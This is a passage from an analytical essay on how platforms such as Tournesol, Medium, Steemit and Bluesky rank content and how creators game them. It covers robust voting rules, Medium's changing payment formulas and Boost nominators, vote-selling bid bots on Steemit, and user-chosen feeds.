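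The system first turns each person's comparisons into scores, by a method related to the one used to rate chess players. Within one person's scores, a more favourable comparison can never lower a video, so the oddity in Community Notes where an unhelpful rating can raise a note cannot arise at this stage. The system then puts everyone's scores on a common scale and combines them. The simplest version of the combining rule is in *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022), which chooses the value *z* that minimises

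*z*²/(2*L*) + Σ |*z* − *θ*ₙ|

where *θ*ₙ is the score from person *n*. The second term alone would give the median. The first pulls the result towards zero, and ensures that no one can move it by more than *L*.

Suppose *L* is 0.1 and ten people each give a video 5. The result is 1.0, because each person can add only 0.1. If an attacker then gives the video −1,000, the result drops to 0.9, while a simple average would drop from 5 to about −86. The drawback is that a video everyone rates 5 needs 50 raters before its score reaches 5. Tournesol uses a variant of this rule that can target a point other than the median and weights each person's score by their voting rights. It also favours videos on which contributors agree.

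Two weaknesses remain. Trust depends on email addresses and vouches, so contributors who rate badly keep as much influence as those who rate well. The common scale comes from the 100 most active contributors with a trust score of at least 0.1, which gives enthusiasts a special role.

Tournesol's scores appear on its own site and, as *Tournesol* (2021) describes, on YouTube through a browser extension. YouTube does not use the scores to rank its feed, so creators have had little reason to manipulate them.

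### Medium pays for applause

Ev Williams, a co-founder of Twitter, started Medium in 2012 as a place where anyone could publish. By early 2017 users were posting about 25,000 pieces a day, and a staff team picked a handful of them for the homepage and emails, according to Pirate Wires' *What happened to Medium*.

That August, Medium began paying selected writers according to "claps", which readers could give as many times as they liked. It divided each member's $5 monthly fee among the writers that member had clapped for. Poynter (2017) reported that Medium compared each reader's claps with the number they usually gave, so readers who clapped a lot did not count for more than those who clapped less.

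This is the user-centric rule from music streaming. A fake member could return no more than the $5 it cost. In Nieman Lab's *Ev Williams on Medium’s Spotify-ish future, why publishers left* (2017), Williams gave a second reason to expect little gaming. He thought claps were harder to manipulate than clicks, views or even time spent, because people clap after they have seen a story.

Authors could still earn more by asking readers for claps. If a member gave one clap each to ten stories and 40 to an eleventh whose author had asked for them, the eleventh would receive 80% of that member's money. Nieman Lab reported that in September 2017, 83% of participants who published a members-only story earned something, with an average of $93.65.

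In October 2019 Medium began paying writers mainly by reading time, which it called "a closer measure of quality and resonance with readers", according to TheWrap's *Medium to Pay Writers Based on Reading Time, Not Likes*. Two years earlier, Williams had considered reading time easier to manipulate than likes. The change gave writers a reason to pad their work, as watch time did for YouTube creators.

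Digiday reported that by 2021 more than 200,000 people had enrolled and Medium had paid out about $28 million. Tony Stubblebine, who had run one of the site's largest publications, became chief executive in 2022. In *What Medium's CEO has learned about technology and journalism* (Albergotti, 2024), he said Medium had been paying for a lot of clickbait.

A new formula followed in August 2023. According to *Write For Money*, a guide by one of the site's writers, the formula added claps, comments, highlights, new followers and the read ratio, which is the share of people who open a story and stay to read it. A misleading headline lowers that ratio because disappointed readers leave. But the formula also paid more for reads by a writer's followers, which gave writers a reason to follow one another as a favour.

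### Sixty-two nominators

Under the 2023 formula, Medium also paid more for stories it had "boosted", meaning that people had picked them for wider distribution. In March 2023, it had invited a first group of outside editors to nominate stories for boosting. Most of these editors ran Medium publications, which are themed collections of stories by many writers.

Online Writing Club's *13 Medium Publications That Can Nominate Your Stories for A Boost* describes Medium's Boost program when Medium had 62 nominators and 8,000 active publications. Each nominator could suggest a few stories a week. Medium's own curators checked them against its guidelines and boosted the ones they approved. Nominators could earn up to $900 a month. One said Medium had accepted nine of his first ten choices.

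*What is Medium's Boost program actually* reports that Medium aimed to give each boosted story at least 500 extra views, and that writers said boosted stories earned five to ten times as much as others. These figures do not isolate the effect of the boost, because nominators looked for stories that readers would like anyway.

Stubblebine told Albergotti in February 2024 that he wanted a system "not gameable" in the way creators usually game platforms, with experts who could spot good writers without an audience. He also said the editors were good at keeping out AI-generated stories. Medium tested AI detectors every couple of weeks and found none good enough, but people noticed such writing quickly. He described editors in AI and Work who could pick out the one plagiarised paragraph in a piece because the voice changed.

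These are the company's own impressions, and nobody can count the fakes that fooled its editors. Stubblebine argued that misjudging whether a person wrote a story hardly matters, since editors shouldn't recommend bad writing by a person either. That is a fair answer for dull stories, but it doesn't address well-written stories that are made up.

Medium also used penalties. In a March 2024 post quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading* (2024), it said it would remove writers from its payment programme for "spam, fraud, AI-generated stories, and other low-quality content". From 1 May it barred AI writing from the paid section, and AI writing elsewhere that was openly labelled was no longer eligible for a boost, according to Plagiarism Today's *Medium Sets New Policies on AI-Generated Writing*.

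Medium became profitable that summer, according to AdExchanger's *Why Medium said no to easy ad money*. This shows that a subscription site could use human curation and still make money. Medium had also closed the expensive publications it ran itself, so curation may not have produced the profit.

### The end of nominations

Medium's relations with some nominators had worsened by then. In *The Day I Let Go of My Darling*, Yildiz describes a colleague whose acceptance rate suddenly fell from about 70% to zero before Medium ended his role. In June 2024, Medium also turned down 90% of Yildiz's nominations. When he asked why, Medium told him it gave no feedback. His writers blamed him, his volunteer editors wanted to quit, and he resigned.

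Yildiz had lost standing and income, and Medium may have had good reasons for the rejections. But without an explanation, a curator cannot learn from a mistake or tell a change in standards from a personal slight.

On 4 May 2026 Stubblebine emailed the nominators that the programme was closing, and nominations stopped on 31 May. Caroll, who had been in the first group of nominators, was sad to see it go but considered the end of human curation inevitable (*Medium Boost is dead, Medium isn't*, 2026). *Medium Boost Nomination Program into Editor Partner Program 2026?* (thebinjiang, 2026), by an editor who runs several publications on the site, reports that Medium's staff would go on looking for stories to boost and that Medium said it had learned a lot from the programme. To thebinjiang, the closure was a clear sign that something was not working. That is one editor's guess, and the closure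 alone does not show whether the nominators chose badly, cost too much or could not keep up with the site.

The replacement, the Editor Partner Program, began on 1 June. *Some Thoughts About The Latest Medium Partner Program update* (thebinjiang, 2026) reports that writers keep everything they earn and that the editor of a story gets a bonus worth 25% of its earnings. A nominator's fee depended on whether Medium's curators agreed with a choice, while a partner editor's bonus depends on how much the story earns, and so on the formula that writers were already trying to satisfy.

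In July Medium published entry rules for its editor programme, which then had 100 publications and 300 editors. *Medium Editor's Program Finally Has Some Clear Requirements* summarises them. A publication had to accept submissions from anyone, earn at least $200 a month, publish no more than 300 stories a month and keep up the share of its stories that Medium judged fit for wide distribution. The article's author, thebinjiang, planned to cut one publication to about ten stories a day to stay under the limit, and had created another to join the programme.

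Medium (2026) announced on 31 August that it would drop the distribution requirement and lower the limit to 100 stories a month. To match a nominator's $900, an editor needs stories that earn $3,600 in total, which is an average of $12 each for 300 stories or $36 each for 100. The lower limit therefore encourages editors to be more selective, but it rewards them for picking stories that will earn well, which may not be the best ones.

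### Steemit and the price of a vote

Steemit, a blogging site launched in 2016, took payment for curation much further. It issued its own digital currency and shared some of the new coins among posts according to votes. Users who locked up more coins in the system had more voting power. At first, 75% of a post's reward went to its author and 25% to the people who voted for it, with early voters getting more.

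The designers hoped people would search for good posts before others found them. But users could earn the same reward without reading, by having software vote for authors whose posts usually did well. They could earn even more by selling their votes. Services known as bid bots gathered the voting power of many users and voted for whichever authors paid.

The table shows why. It uses the example of a vote that directs $10 to a post, and assumes the voter collects the whole curators' share of it. The vote sells for $7.00 under the original split and $4.50 under the later one.

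| What the voter does | Voter receives, 25% share | Voter receives, 50% share |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for a stranger's good post | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Sells the vote | $9.50 | $9.50 |
| Votes for their own post | $10.00 | $10.00 |

The author who buys the vote also profits in either case, because it brings in $7.50 or $5.00, 50 cents more than the author paid. Neither party needs to care what the post contains. In August 2019 the system raised the curators' share to half and gave users some free downvotes to take rewards away from posts with bought votes. In this example, the higher share reduced the extra income from selling a vote instead of voting honestly from $7.00 to $4.50.

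Steemit's curators were investors, so we can learn little from its failure about curators chosen for their taste. The failure does show the danger of letting a curator's vote directly allocate money. Medium's nominators had less temptation because they could not send money to a story on their own, and their pay did not grow with the story's earnings.

### Favours and shared taste

Medium's nominators could still do writers a favour by nominating their stories for a boost. Stubblebine declined to name the nominators, but within a few weeks the Online Writing Club newsletter identified 13, told its readers to join their publications and offered a free ebook that named 36. Writers could then aim their stories at a particular nominator. Nominators could pick stories from publications they edited, so they also had a reason to attract writers by offering a chance of a boost.

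Medium's own staff made a second check of each nomination, so a nominator could not boost a friend's story alone. This protects against poor stories by nominators' friends but does much less for good stories by writers who know no nominators, because staff could not approve a story that nobody had nominated. Random panels would help with both problems but would cost more.

Bias is harder to fix than bribery because honest curators can share it. The panel calculation was based on 54 of the 60 curators judging fairly. If 40 of them dislike the same kind of writing, a random panel of five will usually have a majority against it. Adding more curators with the same bias doesn't correct it, just as adding more reward models built on the same network doesn't correct the mistakes they share. A platform can recruit curators from different backgrounds or require approval from curators who usually disagree,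 but it then has to decide which differences between curators matter.

In Westenberg's *Inside Medium's mission to elevate authentic voices*, Stubblebine responds to the objection that curators are biased by saying that no ranking is neutral, and that one left to algorithms favours whatever gets the most engagement. He is right, though this doesn't make the curators' taste any better. He added that he would worry more if Medium, Substack or Twitter were a monopoly. Bias is therefore a stronger objection to curation on a platform with billions of users than on a magazine-like site whose readers can go elsewhere.

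### Newcomers and the shortage of hours

A system based on trust can shut out people nobody knows yet. Under EigenKarma, a new user has no weight in anyone's network, so a first post may never reach the people who would upvote it. Ranking by engagement has a similar problem because it uses past engagement to make predictions. Curators can do better if someone sends them work by strangers, as random panels would. A platform could also reserve part of its curators' time for newcomers, as EigenTrust reserved some downloads for them.

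Curators' time is the tightest limit. If 25,000 posts arrived each day and five curators spent four minutes each judging every post, the work would take 8,333 hours a day, or more than a thousand people on eight-hour shifts. Medium's first 62 nominators, at three stories a week each, could have put forward 186 stories a week, about 0.1% of the number users posted weekly in 2017.

Software could first narrow the 25,000 posts to 500. Five judgments on each would take 167 hours, or about one workday for 21 people. If the software picks posts by predicted engagement, creators still have to game it to reach the panel, but tricks alone no longer earn a high ranking. The software would still miss excellent posts that attract little attention, so the platform should add some posts at random.

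Random checks can also deter gaming in the posts that curators don't read. Suppose curators check one in 20 of a creator's posts, and a creator caught cheating loses the income from the next 30. Each dishonest post then costs the creator 1.5 posts' income on average, so a trick that only doubles a post's income loses money. This deters creators who have an income to lose, but not people using throwaway accounts, which AI has made easier to fill. Stubblebine told Westenberg that Medium was getting four times as much spam as before, and that editors had to sort through it.

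### Writing for the curator

A curator's taste is a proxy, like engagement or revenue, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. Once curators decide who gets an audience, creators will study the curators. One nominator advised writers to hook their readers fast, and newsletters sold or gave away advice on getting a boost.

Stubblebine answered that writing to impress an expert improves the writing. He argued that people who write for the widest audience are pursuing small sums, while those who show real knowledge can win much better work. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, tricks disappear when they take more effort than quality does. Explaining a programming tool properly may well take less effort than fooling someone who uses it every day.

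Medium's nominators looked for stories written from experience, but an editor cannot easily check whether a touching personal story is true. A skilled writer could invent one, as could a language model trained on essays that had already won a boost, and the curator's approval would then show only that the story was convincing. Curators are therefore a stronger defence where they can check the work themselves, as with code, recipes or a summary of a public document.

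### Feeds that users choose

All these problems are worse if users cannot leave a bad curator. Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, has let anyone publish a feed since May 2023, and users can follow several feeds and switch between them. The feed's maker runs a program that returns a list of posts, chosen by hand, by keyword or by a formula, and Bluesky displays them in that order.

When people choose their own curators, a creator who bribes the maker of one feed reaches only that feed's followers, and some of those may leave if its quality drops. A newcomer whom one curator ignores can try another. Nobody has to decide who should appoint judges for everyone, since people with different tastes can pick different curators.

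Competition between feeds helps only when users can notice a feed's problems. They can tell when a feed has become dull, but not which good posts it leaves out or whether someone paid for a post's placement. Feed makers who want more followers may also start choosing whatever holds attention, which would recreate the ranking their feeds were meant to replace. Spammers can get into keyword feeds by adding the right word to any post.

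Many people will never choose their curators, just as many of Meta's users kept whichever setting for showing likes they were given. Even a platform that lets users choose needs someone to choose for new users. If most of Bluesky's users stay with the feed the company provides, that feed remains the one most worth gaming. A commenter on *A Meritocracy of Taste* raised the same problem for visitors who have not logged in, and suggested showing them what a few special administrators had upvoted.
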